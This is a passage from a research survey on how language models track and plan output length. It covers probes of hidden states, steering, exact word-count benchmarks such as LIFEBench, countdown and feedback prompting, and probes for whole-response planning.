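| Gemma-3-4B | 63.9–75.1% across the family | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.85 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.87 |

The largest GPT-2 has several times as many parameters as Pythia-410m but does far worse, so size does not explain these differences. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the training data matter more, in particular how much wrapped text they contain.

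The two Pythia models show that a probe's score is a weak guide to behaviour. A probe can read the count about equally well in both, but the larger model predicts line breaks nearly twice as often. The smaller model may be worse at inferring the line width or at using the count. Gemma-3-4B, by contrast, has a low probe score even though its family does the task well. A linear probe may be a poor way to read a count that lies on a curve.

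As in Haiku, the open models' average states for successive counts mostly trace a smooth curve, though three dimensions capture most of it and the count is easiest to read somewhat later in the network. The project reproduces the finding that models keep a readable count. Because it tested only one line width and included no interventions, it does not test the boundary heads or whether the count causes the line breaks.

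### How many tokens the model has written

The count for a line restarts at every line break, so a model would need a count for the whole response to stop after 100 words.

Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, had models from the Llama, Phi-3 and Qwen-2.5 families shorten single sentences. They then trained a small neural network to predict, from the hidden states at each token, how many tokens the model had written so far. The network predicted this best from the attention output of the second layer, where $R^2$ was above 0.9 in almost every test and often reached 0.99.

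Despite the paper's title, this number is a position in the output, not the length of the finished text. A model could encode that it has written 12 tokens without encoding anything about whether it will write 15 or 50. The position was also just as easy to read when the prompt asked for no particular length.

In Llama-2-13B, the best individual hidden unit predicted the position with an $R^2$ of 0.11 when the prompt set no length. When the prompt gave the length of the original sentence, the number of tokens to delete and the number to keep, the best unit reached 0.38. So the detailed request seems to activate units that track position more closely.

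Moon and colleagues then multiplied the most predictive units by various factors while the model wrote. With the detailed prompt, positive factors made the summaries shorter and negative factors made them longer. In one example, the model normally reduced a 22-word sentence to 7 words. With a factor of 10 it wrote 6 words, and with a factor of −10 it wrote 19. Scaling the least predictive units changed nothing.

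One explanation is that a larger value in these units makes the model act as if it were further along, so it finishes sooner. But with the two simpler prompts, positive factors did not shorten the text. And in newer models that use grouped-query attention, where several attention heads share part of their computation, scaling the units had little effect until the researchers fine-tuned the models on the task.

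### Predicting how much is left

Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, tried to read the remaining length directly. If a response has $T$ tokens in total, then after token $t$ the number left is

$$r_t = T - t$$

Two linear probes were trained on responses from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The *completion length probe* reads the hidden states at the last token of the prompt and predicts the length of the response, $T$, before the model has written anything. The *remaining count probe* reads the hidden states at every token of the response and predicts how many tokens are left, $r_t$.

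A probe can do fairly well by learning how long responses in a dataset tend to be, so the researchers compared both probes with a baseline that always predicts the median. They also compared the second probe with a countdown that starts from the first probe's prediction and subtracts one for each token. If the second probe beats the countdown, the states during the response must contain information about the length that the first probe's prediction didn't include.

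On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the completion length probe for Llama-3.1-8B had a mean absolute error of 42 tokens, compared with 59 for always predicting the median length. Across the models and the five natural-language datasets, the probe's error was between 0.57 and 0.88 times that of the median, a modest improvement. When the prompt asked the model to count down from a given number, which fixes the length, the error for Llama fell from 150 tokens to 5.

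The next table gives the errors during the response for the same model, in tokens.

| Task | Median | Countdown | Remaining count probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 70.2 | 44.0 | 36.6 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 151.2 | 123.3 | 109.9 |
| Multiple choice with reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 172.5 | 123.3 | 123.6 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 61.1 | 60.9 | 50.1 |
| Counting down from a number | 117.8 | 4.8 | 4.4 |

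The probe beat the median in all 20 combinations of model and dataset, and in 13 of them it beat the countdown by more than one token. In the other seven, reading the states during the response did not measurably improve on the first estimate.

All these figures exclude responses that reached the 1,024-token limit. For Llama, this removed about a third of the responses in the dataset with the longest reasoning, so the results provide little evidence about whether very long responses can be predicted from the states.

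### What the prompt gives away

Much of a response's length is predictable from the question. Merzouk and colleagues used a simple statistical model to predict response length from the length and words of each GSM8K prompt, without using hidden states. Its error was 50.5 tokens, so it achieved about half of the probe's improvement over the median baseline.

Llama also answered each question ten times. Because sampling is random, the length of a typical answer differed by about 35 tokens from the median of the other nine. No predictor that sees only the prompt can do much better than that. The probe's error of 42 tokens is therefore fairly close to the limit. The probe closes 69 percent of the gap between the median baseline's error and that limit, while the model based on surface features closes 34 percent.

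If Llama used a single mechanism to track the remaining length, we might expect a probe trained on one kind of text to work on others. Probes trained on natural language beat the median on a different dataset in 29 of 44 tests, but probes trained on the two counting tasks did so in only 2 of 28. In the counting tasks, a probe can use anything connected with the number in the prompt or the number the model has reached, neither of which helps with a trivia question. A probe's success on one dataset is therefore weak evidence for a general mechanism, though these results don't rule one out.

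Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations*, had a practical reason to predict length. Servers process several responses together and waste computation when short ones have to wait for long ones. Instead of reading only the last token of the prompt, their method averages the hidden states of all its tokens. It gives more weight to positions where the next token is uncertain, as measured by the entropy $H_i$ of the next-token distribution:

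$$w_i = \frac{e^{H_i}}{\sum_j e^{H_j}}$$

With Qwen2.5 7B, this gave an average error of 103 tokens, compared with 127 when the predictor read only the last token of the prompt. Useful information about length is therefore spread over the prompt, not all held in the last token. A second version updates the prediction as the response grows. On responses sampled during reinforcement learning, it reduced the error from 95 tokens to 81.

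Being able to decide when to output the end-of-sequence token doesn't require a model's states to contain signals about the eventual length, although Xie and colleagues argue that it does. The writer with a constant 1 percent chance of stopping also decides when to stop, but nothing in that writer's state predicts when. A model could likewise stop whenever its answer looks complete, without having estimated the length earlier.

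In one of their results, the predictor can't have been using the plan of the model that wrote the text. It predicted the length of responses by GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose hidden states are not public, so it must have used the hidden states of some other network. With only the conversation as input, its average error was 87 tokens for GPT-4 and 68 for Claude 2, the lowest of the eight methods they compared on these responses.

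### The jump at "Wait"

The median and the countdown never rise during a response, but the remaining count probe's estimate can. Merzouk and colleagues looked at what happens when a model interrupts its reasoning with "Wait", usually to reconsider something. They used Qwen3-4B because Llama never wrote "Wait" in its answers to the test problems.

The word "Wait" occurred 55 times in 45 responses. The probe's prediction of the remaining length rose by an average of 73 tokens at the word, compared with an average fall of 0.7 at similar positions in other responses. It rose in 95 percent of cases. In one response, the prediction rose from 71 tokens to 277, still well short of the true number of about 800.

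"Wait" is a single token with its own effect on the hidden states, and long continuations often follow it in the probe's training data, so the probe may have learned to add about 70 tokens whenever that word appears. The comparison positions had other tokens, so they cannot rule this out. The increase therefore doesn't establish that the model revised its plan to include more work.

### Steering the length of an answer

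To test whether the probe's direction affects the output, Merzouk and colleagues added it to Llama's hidden states at every token while the model solved the GSM8K problems. In layer 24, a strength of −8 shortened the average answer from 227 to 155 tokens, and +8 lengthened it to 283. In between, the length rose steadily with strength. The answers remained fairly predictable to the unsteered model, which suggests they were still fluent, but the researchers did not check whether they were still correct.

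The other layers they tried did not behave this way. A strength of +4 made the answers shorter in layer 8, but in layer 16 it made 67 percent of them run to the 1,024-token limit. The researchers chose layer 24 and the range from −8 to +8 after seeing the results. They also did not try random directions of the same strength, so other vectors might lengthen and shorten answers too.

The steering acted at every token, so it may only have made the end-of-sequence token slightly less likely each time, without the model using any estimate of how much text was left. Merzouk and colleagues are careful about this and avoid the word "plan" for their own results.

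Work on models that write out their reasoning makes the stronger claim that they plan its length in advance. According to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a linear predictor can estimate the number of reasoning tokens from the hidden state at the special token that opens the reasoning. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), steering vectors that made the reasoning longer also raised such a predictor's estimate, by an amount close to the real change. The paper takes this as evidence that the vectors control how much reasoning the model plans to do. However, a vector that made the question seem harder would probably have both effects, even if the model had not stored any length.

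### A target or a forecast?

The probes may be detecting either a *target*, which is a length the model acts to reach by adding material or wrapping up, or a *forecast* of how long such answers usually run. Someone who starts to explain a six-step recipe can estimate how long the explanation will take without aiming for that length, and the estimate need not affect anything they say.

In ordinary responses, the model seems more likely to be forecasting a length than aiming for one. The prompts in the natural-language tests didn't ask for a particular length, so the model had no obvious reason to aim for one. The same prompt led to answers of quite different lengths, and a good part of the predictable variation came from the wording of the question. A jump at "Wait" also fits a forecast better, since a model aiming for a total would have to shorten what follows to make up for the detour. This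 isn't decisive, because the model could revise its target instead.

The steering result is the main evidence for a target, but it fits both readings, because a direction that predicts length may also represent something that produces length, such as how many steps the model spells out.

Line-breaking shows that a model can hold a target, in the sense that it compares its character count with a fixed line width, and changing the count changes what it writes. But the text supplies that width, and lines in these tests are at most 150 characters long. A request for exactly 100 words also supplies a number, but whether the model uses a similar mechanism for it is still unknown.

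### Experiments that could separate them

The most direct test would be to add padding to a model's unfinished response. Suppose a user asks for 100 words, and after the model has written 50, a researcher inserts 20 words that add no content. The model should then write about 30 more words if it is aiming for a total of 100, but about 50, as it would have without the padding, if it is only working through its material. Running the same test without a requested length would show whether models ever aim for a particular length on their own.

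A second experiment would set the remaining length to a particular value, as Gurnee and colleagues did with characters. The researcher would take the average state for "40 tokens left", insert it at one position in many responses, and count how many tokens follow. If the count is usually close to 40, the model is using the number. If the responses only get a bit longer or shorter, the state probably represents something less precise. Inserting it only once also avoids the problem with steering at every token.

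Merzouk and colleagues suggest removing the natural activity along the probe's direction while the model writes. If that activity is a forecast that nothing else in the model uses, the length of the text should stay the same. But that result would be hard to interpret, as with any patch that has no effect. To test the jump at "Wait", researchers could insert the word where the reasoning is correct, and look for cases where the model revises its reasoning without using that word.

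Researchers could also halve the remaining length early in an answer and look at what the model cuts. If it drops an example or merges two steps, the count has influenced how it uses the space. If the text stays the same but breaks off sooner, the count only controls when the model stops.

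## Why exact word counts are missed, and what fixes them

Models often miss an exact word count, even a very small one, when their hidden states contain a good estimate of how much they have written. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models 100 short factual questions and told them to answer in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. They limited answers to 120 tokens and switched off GPT-5.5's reasoning, which left little room for drafting. They also asked seven of the models for answers in a looser range of 8 to 12 words.

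| Model | Exact number of words | Between 8 and 12 words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.3% | not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.7% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.3% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 55.3% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.0% | not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.7% | 73.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 53.7% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 36.3% | 92.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 34.3% | not tested |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 26.7% | not tested |
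| Mistral Small | 24.7% | 76.7% |

The other two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored below 10 percent on exact counts. Their saved answers averaged about three words regardless of the target length, and the researchers could not rule out a fault in how their software stored the answers.

Most of the misses were small. On average, the 11 models in the table hit the exact number half the time, and their mean absolute error was 0.71 words. So a model can estimate length well and still miss the exact count about half the time.

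Some misses must come from how a model interprets or prioritizes the request, and not just from poor counting, because rewording the request can greatly change the success rate. In a later run, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 81 percent of the time with "Answer using exactly N words" but only 36 percent with "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N". GPT-5.5 hardly changed between the two. When the instruction was "Use no word count except N", success across the 11 models fell to 19 percent, and GPT-5.5 answered a question about gold with just "Au".

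### Longer targets

*LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test for longer texts. It covers 26 models from early 2025 and earlier, in English and Chinese, with ten targets from 16 to 8,192 words (or Chinese characters). The tasks are answering questions, summarizing, reasoning and creative writing. The table gives the average deviation, as a share of the target, when the request was for an exact length.

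| Model | 16 | 128 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 1% | 5% | 8% | 16% | 66% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 131% | 13% | 15% | 26% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17% | 12% | 57% | 37% | 35% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14% | 22% | 10% | 65% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 146% | 39% | 48% | 92% | 108% |

The very high figures at 16 words probably come from a few answers that were far too long, since one answer of 400 words to a request for 16 has a deviation of 2,400 percent. To limit the influence of such answers, Zhang and colleagues convert the deviation $d$ of each answer into a score:

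$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 100\,e^{5d} & \text{if the text is too short } (d < 0) \\ 100\,e^{-2d} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A text that is 10 percent too long scores 82, and one that is 10 percent too short scores 61, on the grounds that users can cut extra text more easily than they can add missing text.

Models rarely hit an exact word count at these lengths. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (Xie and Lee, 2025) found that GPT-4.1 did so in 4.5 percent of cases on the same benchmark, with an average deviation of 22 percent.

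Models do much better on "at most" and "at least" than on "exactly". Averaged over all lengths, o3-mini scored 75 for "exactly", 99.5 for "at most" and 97 for "at least". GPT-4o scored 49, 97 and 73. But "at most" is easy to satisfy by writing very little. GPT-4o mini tends to stop early, so it got a perfect score for "at most 8,192 words" and 1.7 for "exactly 8,192 words". "At least" gets harder to satisfy as the length grows. Nearly all the models satisfied it up to 512 words, but 18 of the 26 scored below 40 at 8,192.

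Some of the failures happen because models can't produce long text. When the target was 8,192 words, models refused the task or broke off early in more than 10 percent of responses on average. But o3-mini fell only 12 percent short on average when asked for at least 8,192 words, and missed by 66 percent when asked for exactly 8,192. It could evidently write roughly that much, but asking for an exact number made it write much less.

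### Do models know how long their texts are?

Zhang and colleagues also had models add a word count to the end of their answers. For short targets, the models tended to write too much and report too few words, while for long targets they tended to write too little and report too many. We would expect this if miscounting caused the length errors, because a model that counts 80 words when it has written 120 will keep going.

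But a model that repeats the requested number would produce the same pattern. If it writes 150 words when asked for 100 and then reports 100, it appears to have underestimated by 50. One of the models, GLM-4-9B-Chat, did report the requested number however many words it had written.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, used a better test. They had Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B write 1,000 summaries of government reports, with targets between 100 and 400 tokens. They then gave each summary back to the model that wrote it and asked how long it was. This let them compare two errors:

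- the *estimation error*, between the length the model stated and the actual length
- the *control error*, between the actual length and the requested length

Both errors grew with length in all three models, whether the researchers used tokens, words or sentences as the unit. This alone doesn't show that the two errors are connected. If a model's estimates and its texts were each off by 20 percent for unrelated reasons, both errors would still grow with length.

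Llama estimated word counts much better than token counts, and it also controlled word counts better. On the government reports, it missed word targets by 33 words on average and token targets by 109 tokens, although the targets covered the same range of numbers. The Qwen models that estimated length better also tended to control it better. Three models are too few to establish a rule, and a generally more capable model might do both better for other reasons.

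A model that estimates the length of its own text poorly may still keep a count internally. Moon and colleagues could read a model's position in a short summary from its hidden states very accurately. To state the length of a finished text, the model must turn that information into a number. It might fail at this and still use its internal position to decide when to stop.

### Words are not tokens

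The position that Moon and colleagues found was measured in tokens, but users usually ask for a number of words. Long words and punctuation add tokens, so a model that counted its tokens perfectly would still have to estimate its word count.

An accurate token count isn't enough for an exact word count, because words vary in how many tokens they use. Suppose words average 1.3 tokens, with a standard deviation of 0.6 (both figures are invented). If the variations are independent, the length of 100 words has a standard deviation of 6 tokens, or about 4.6 words. A writer who stopped at exactly 130 tokens would hit 100 words only about 9 percent of the time. To hit the exact count reliably, the model also has to keep track of where words begin and end.

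*Length Value Model* (2026) removes this problem by keeping LIFEBench's tasks and targets but measuring length in each model's own tokens. A target in tokens may not be easier to meet, since people write about "500-word essays" and hardly ever about 650-token ones. That could be why Llama did so much better with words than with tokens, though Qwen3-8B had a slightly larger error with words.

The mismatch can also distort tests. Xie and Lee asked 11 models "How many tokens are in the sentence above?" and counted an answer as correct if it matched the number of words, or of characters in Chinese. Accuracy was at least 95 percent for one or two words and below 20 percent on average for ten, but some of the wrong answers may have been reasonable attempts to count tokens. Researchers also count words differently. Zhan and colleagues' software splits text at spaces, so it counts "well-known" as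 one word, while LIFEBench's search pattern counts two. These differences hardly affect average error, but they can determine whether a text has exactly the requested number of words.

### Counting down in the text

The most direct remedy is to make the model write the count into its answer. Xie and Lee add instructions to the prompt that tell the model to write the number of words left, then one word, then the next lower number, and so on. After the last word it writes zero and stops, and software removes the numbers. A twelve-word version of the gardener's sentence would look like this:

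12 After 11 lunch 10 the 9 tired 8 old 7 gardener 6 sat 5 down 4 and 3 ate 2 an 1 apple. 0

If the model numbers each word as it writes, it can get the length right through a series of predictions that each depend on text it has just written. Without the numbers, it would need some internal record that, for example, "apple" is the twelfth word.

| Text so far ends in | Next item | What the model needs |
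|---|---|---|
| 12 After | 11 | the last number, minus one |
| 11 | lunch | a word that fits the sentence |
| 4 and 3 | ate | a word that the last two can complete |
| 1 apple. | 0 | the last number, minus one |
| 0 | end-of-sequence token | the rule to stop at zero |

The countdown tracks how many words remain, but the model still has to write a good sentence that ends on time. When it reaches "3", it needs a verb that can complete the sentence with two more words. If it writes "carefully" instead, the countdown will still end on time, but the sentence will probably be bad. Each number is also another chance for a mistake, so small error rates add up in a long countdown.

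Xie and Lee tested this by requesting English texts of 1 to 1,000 words on any topic. Average error is again expressed as a share of the requested word count.

| Model | Exact, plain request | Exact, countdown | Average error, plain request | Average error, countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.9% | 94.2% | 24% | below 1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.7% | 86.8% | 147% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 1.3% | 78.0% | 59% | 11% |
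| Qwen3-8B | 0.6% | 72.1% | 162% | 7% |
| o4-mini | 41.6% | 51.2% | 4% | 48% |

With the countdown, o4-mini hit the exact word count more often, but its average error grew much larger. The model sometimes refused or stopped after the first few numbers, and Xie and Lee suspect that it misinterpreted the countdown as a request to reveal its hidden reasoning. Qwen3-8B had a similar problem on a set of more complicated instructions, where its exact hits rose from 2 to 41 percent but its average error rose from 23 words to 464.

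With those instructions, GPT-4.1 hit the exact word count 74.9 percent of the time, up from 9.7 percent. (The paper's abstract gives a figure of more than 95 percent, but its results table doesn't support this.) Another model's rating of the answers' quality fell from 4.8 to 4.1. When GPT-4.1 wrote a free draft and then revised it with a countdown, it hit the exact count 67 percent of the time and its quality score was 5.3. With a draft in its context, the model can work out the content before it has to fit the words to the countdown.

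The countdown method was less reliable on LIFEBench, where it raised GPT-4.1's rate of exact word counts from 4.5 to 39 percent. Four of the seven models stayed above 60 percent for targets up to 256 words, but accuracy declined for longer targets. Most of its failures were one word short.

### Numbering a draft and rewriting it

*Plan-and-Write* (Akinfaderin, Subramanian and Sehwag, 2025) separates the counting from the final text. Its prompt tells the model to write its summary as a numbered list, one word per line, and then rewrite the same words as a paragraph.

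The experiment used six models and one document, Amazon's 2023 letter to shareholders, with targets from 20 to 5,000 words. Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved most, and its average deviation from the target fell from 14.1 to 8.8 percent. Three other Claude models also improved under at least one of the two counting prompts, but their gains were small compared with the variation between attempts. Mistral Large got worse. Llama 3.1 70B had an average deviation of only 2.7 percent without any counting, so counting could reduce it only slightly.

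Even when the list has exactly 100 words, the model can drop one while rewriting the list as a paragraph. One of the published examples has 99 words. Xie and Lee's method avoids this error because software removes the numbers without changing the words.

Akinfaderin and colleagues also tried the method on stories, where five of the six models did better with a plain request. They conclude that planning and counting help more with condensing information than with creative writing. But their story prompt told the models to outline the plot and develop it to the right length, not to number the words. The result is therefore evidence about outlining under a length limit and provides little evidence about visible counting.

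### A count supplied by software

Xiao and colleagues give language models a running count of their text, like the total a word processor displays so that writers don't have to count. Their software pauses the model at the end of each sentence, counts the text so far, inserts the number and lets the model continue. The researchers explain the numbers in the prompt.

For summaries of the government reports, this reduced Qwen3-8B's average error from 61 words to 21 and raised the share of summaries within 10 words of the target from 6 to 48 percent. Llama's average error fell from 33 words to 16. These results suggest that not knowing the length was a cause of the errors. They are better evidence for this than the correlation between estimation and control, because the researchers supplied the missing count and control improved.

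The remaining errors may occur because models often miss even short targets by a word or two. Suppose a user asks for 100 words, and after several sentences the software inserts "88". The model now has to write a twelve-word sentence, and it gets no further count until that sentence is finished. When Xiao and colleagues asked for a number of *sentences* instead, the model only had to stop when the inserted number matched the request. Qwen3-8B then wrote the exact number of sentences in 98 percent of biographies, compared with 26 percent without feedback.

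Feedback didn't always help. With token targets on the government reports, it raised the share of Qwen3-4B's responses that came within 10 tokens from 12 to 21 percent, but the average error also rose slightly. On general questions, feedback lowered the judged quality of Qwen3-8B's answers, from 8.1 to 7.5 for word targets, apparently because adjusting the length made the answers worse. Xiao and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on its own responses with the counts inserted. This restored the quality, and the average error was 14 words, compared with 46 for the original model without feedback.

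### Training models to hit a length

In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) try to improve length control without any visible count. They combine two kinds of training on four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

The main part is reinforcement learning with a reward that depends only on how close each response is to the requested length. If the target is $c$ words and the response has $L$, the reward is

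$$R = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{|L - c|}{c}\right)$$

The other part reuses the same responses. The software adds the instruction "Count how many words are in the text above?" after each one and trains the model to give the true number. Even a response of the wrong length is useful here, because its actual length is always known. The counting task starts with a small weight, which declines to zero by the end of training.

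| LIFEBench score for exact lengths | Original | Reinforcement learning only | LARFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.0 | 54.1 | 66.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8 | 70.9 | 80.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.9 | 64.0 | 69.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.9 | 67.4 | 77.5 |

All the targets in this test were below 4,000 words because the models could not write much more. The average deviation for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 31 to 11 percent. In three of the four models, most of the gain came from reinforcement learning alone.

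These are reductions in average error, and the training gives little incentive to match the count exactly. A response of 101 words to a request for 100 earns a reward of 0.99, so the model loses almost nothing by going one word over.

One experiment complicates the idea that poor counting causes poor length control. Zhang and colleagues trained models only to count the words in finished texts, and the models' scores for hitting a requested length barely changed. Llama-3.2-3B went from 40.9 to 40.7 and Qwen2.5-3B from 46.0 to 46.8. After reinforcement learning, though, the models that had first been trained to count scored 3.9 points higher on average than those that hadn't. So learning to count the words in a finished text seems to prepare a model to control length, but the model doesn't automatically apply that skill while writing.

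Zhang and colleagues also probed the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B for the length of its response. At the last token, the length was readable from the second layer onward. At the first token, before the model had written the rest, the length was barely readable in the early layers and became much clearer around layer 10. The LARFT model had the highest correlation at both tokens. The researchers interpret the first-token result as a sign that the model plans how long its response will be.

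If the test prompts requested a length, as the training prompts did, a simpler explanation is that the probe could be using the number in the prompt, as in Merzouk and colleagues' counting tasks. That number predicts the response's length better when the model follows the request more closely. To rule this out, researchers could keep the requested length fixed and test whether the probe predicts which responses will be slightly too long or too short.

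### Drafting, counting and revising

A model that writes out its reasoning can combine several of these methods without special instructions. Zhang and colleagues read the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet for targets of 16, 1,024 and 8,192 words. The model wrote a draft, counted the words and revised it if the count was wrong.

The best results on LIFEBench came from a reasoning model, o3-mini, which scored 96.7 out of 100 for targets of 16 words. Since even one extra word lowers an answer's score by about 12 points, at least 72 percent of these answers must have been exact. The later o4-mini gave the exact count for 42 percent of Xie and Lee's plain requests for up to 1,000 words, compared with 2 percent for GPT-4.1.

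Reasoning didn't help every model, though. Several models in LIFEBench have a version with reasoning and one without. These are their average scores for exact lengths:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.4 | 61.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 52.1 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.6 | 57.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48.4 | 44.0 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that drafting and counting partly solve the problem for short targets and fail for long ones. Claude's scores don't fully fit this conclusion. Reasoning made no difference at 16 words (58.0 with it and 58.5 without), and the largest gains, of about 10 to 12 points, came at 2,048 words and above. Claude probably didn't count thousands of words one by one, since numbering every word of an 8,192-word draft would take more than 16,000 tokens. Reasoning may have helped at those lengths in another way, such as by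 letting the model outline the text first.

The evidence from 2026 is less direct. With its reasoning off, GPT-5.5 missed more than a third of Zhan and colleagues' very short targets, so even a strong recent model could benefit from checking its answer. Vasileva's experiments with many constraints also suggest that checking helps, since models did better when they corrected their answers but not when they planned them first. None of these studies compares a current model's exact word counts with reasoning on and off.

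### What a correct length shows

When a model hits 500 words by using a countdown, its plan for the length is explicit in Maar and colleagues' sense, so the result is almost no evidence about whether its hidden states represent a target length. The same is true when software supplies the count.

These methods could still reveal planning in the choice of words. If a text with a countdown ends naturally at zero, the model probably used the remaining number to decide what to include. Researchers could test this by changing the number, without access to hidden states. If they replaced "6" with "3" after "gardener" in the gardener's sentence, a model that uses the number to choose its words should drop "sat down and" and write only "ate an apple". Inserting a false total at the end of a sentence would test the same thing over a longer passage.

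Short answers without a visible count are better evidence of hidden control over length. Claude Opus 4.8's success rate of 82 percent corresponds to an error with a standard deviation of about 0.4 words, which is hard to achieve without some record of length. But many of the questions have familiar answers of a particular length. "Jupiter is the largest planet" has five words, and a model could choose it because it knows the sentence. When GPT-4o mini needed five words, it gave the equally familiar six-word sentence "The capital of France is Paris". A stricter test would ask for the same unfamiliar fact in 9, 10, 11 and 12 words, so that no stock sentence could fit every request.

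## What is settled before a passage is written

A model could settle the topic, order and any conclusion of a passage at different times. Suppose a user asks whether a town should repair its bridge, and wants the reasons before the verdict. The model might have a verdict by the end of the prompt and write reasons to suit it. Or it might reach the verdict only by writing the reasons, and the finished answer could read the same in both cases.

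Sampling many answers to the same prompt gives a rough measure of how far the prompt determines the verdict, without looking inside the model. If 19 of 20 answers favour repair, the prompt nearly fixes the verdict. If only 10 do, random draws along the way decide it, and nobody could predict it reliably from the hidden states at the end of the prompt. But even 19 out of 20 doesn't show when the model worked out the verdict, because it may need to write the same reasons each time to reach it.

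### A few tokens ahead

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to read upcoming tokens from a model's hidden states, though only a few tokens ahead. It studied GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", this model writes "New York City". The hidden state at "in" has to produce "New", and the study tested whether it also contains information about "York".

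Pal and colleagues first trained linear models to predict the later token from that one state. They also copied the state into a second run of GPT-J on an unrelated prompt, such as "Tell me something about", to see whether the second run would continue with "New York City". Ordinary prompts worked poorly, so they trained an artificial prompt, made of ten adjustable vectors, to draw the information out. With this prompt, they recovered the token after the next one in more than 48 percent of cases. A bigram model, which predicts only from how often one token follows another, did so in 20.1 percent.

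The 48 percent probably overstates what the single state contains. In this method, the second run also receives the correct tokens in between, so its input already includes "New" when it predicts "York". The linear models had only the hidden state, and they were correct about 25 percent of the time at layer 14, where the artificial prompt worked best. Some of the difference may also come from the second run using GPT-J's later layers, which the linear models can't use.

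The test also used only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. Accuracy with the artificial prompt rose from 26 percent where the model was least confident to 95 percent where it was most confident, so later tokens were easiest to recover where the text was most predictable. Pal and colleagues tested no further than three tokens past the next one, far short of the end of a paragraph.

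### Six properties of a whole response

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to predict properties of a model's whole response before the model had written any of it. They trained small neural networks on the hidden states at the end of the prompt, taken from four tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and from the base version of each.

| Property | What the probe had to predict | Random guessing |
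|---|---|---|
| Response length | number of tokens | – |
| Reasoning steps | number of steps in a solution to a mathematics problem | – |
| Character | which of four animals appears in a story | 25% |
| Multiple-choice answer | which of five options the model picks after explaining | 20% |
| Answer confidence | whether the model's answer will be correct | 50% |
| Factual consistency | whether the model's verdict on a statement will be true | 50% |

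The probes beat random guessing on all four classification tasks. For the tuned Qwen2-7B, the predicted and actual response lengths had a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 means a perfect ordering. For reasoning steps it was 0.82. When the probes were tested on a different set of prompts from the one they were trained on, the correlations fell to 0.64 and 0.66.

Dong and colleagues suggest that models learn to plan content during pretraining but need further tuning to plan the structure of a response. The results for response length fit this, since the base Qwen2-7B reached a correlation of only 0.57. The results for reasoning steps conflict with it, because the base model's correlation was 0.84, slightly higher than the tuned model's.

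A probe can predict the last two properties in the table even though the model presumably doesn't plan them. It can predict a wrong answer to a medical question, for example, because the hidden states differ between questions the model can answer and questions it can't. The same may be true of the other properties, so being able to predict them doesn't by itself show that the model planned them.

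Dong and colleagues address one kind of false success, which they call a *first-token shortcut*, where the next token reveals the later property. For example, if a model may answer a yes/no question in English or French, a probe that detects the language could distinguish "oui" from "yes" without using any information about the answer itself. To prevent this, they told models to write an analysis before choosing an option, so that the opening words would not reveal the choice.

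They also applied their probes at later points in the response. Accuracy started high, fell in the middle and rose again near the end. They interpret this as a general plan at the start, then attention to local wording, then a clearer plan. But they had trained the probes on states at the end of the prompt, so accuracy may have fallen simply because the probes work less well on states from the middle of a story. The later rise is unsurprising, because most of the story has been written by then.

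Dong and colleagues also asked the models to predict how long their answers would be or which animal they would write about. The base models' predictions were about as accurate as chance, and the tuned models' were only a little better. Dong and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain more information about the response than a model can output when asked. But asking the question changes the prompt, so the model may then write about a different animal.

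### What the prompt already implies

A story that opens beside a pond will probably include a duck or a frog. A reader could guess this from the opening, and so could a probe trained on the states of any model that had processed it. Random guessing is therefore a weak baseline for Dong's animal test. The same links between prompts and animals could also hold in other datasets, so a probe that succeeds on new prompts may still be relying on them.

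A stronger test would be to train the same probe on a different model's states for the same prompts. If it predicted the first model's animals equally well, it would be using information implied by the prompt. Xie and colleagues showed that this can happen with response length when they predicted the length of answers by GPT-4 and Claude 2 without access to either model's states. The results would point to something particular to the first model, such as a preference for foxes, only if the probe predicted better from that model's own states.

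Hanna and Ameisen's objection is about cause. In the replacement experiment from the first section, the animal changed in under 30 percent of cases, and seldom to the animal from the other prompt. Their probes also worked unevenly across the Qwen-3 family, scoring near 0.6 on the 8B and 32B models but below 0.5 on the others, even the 14B.

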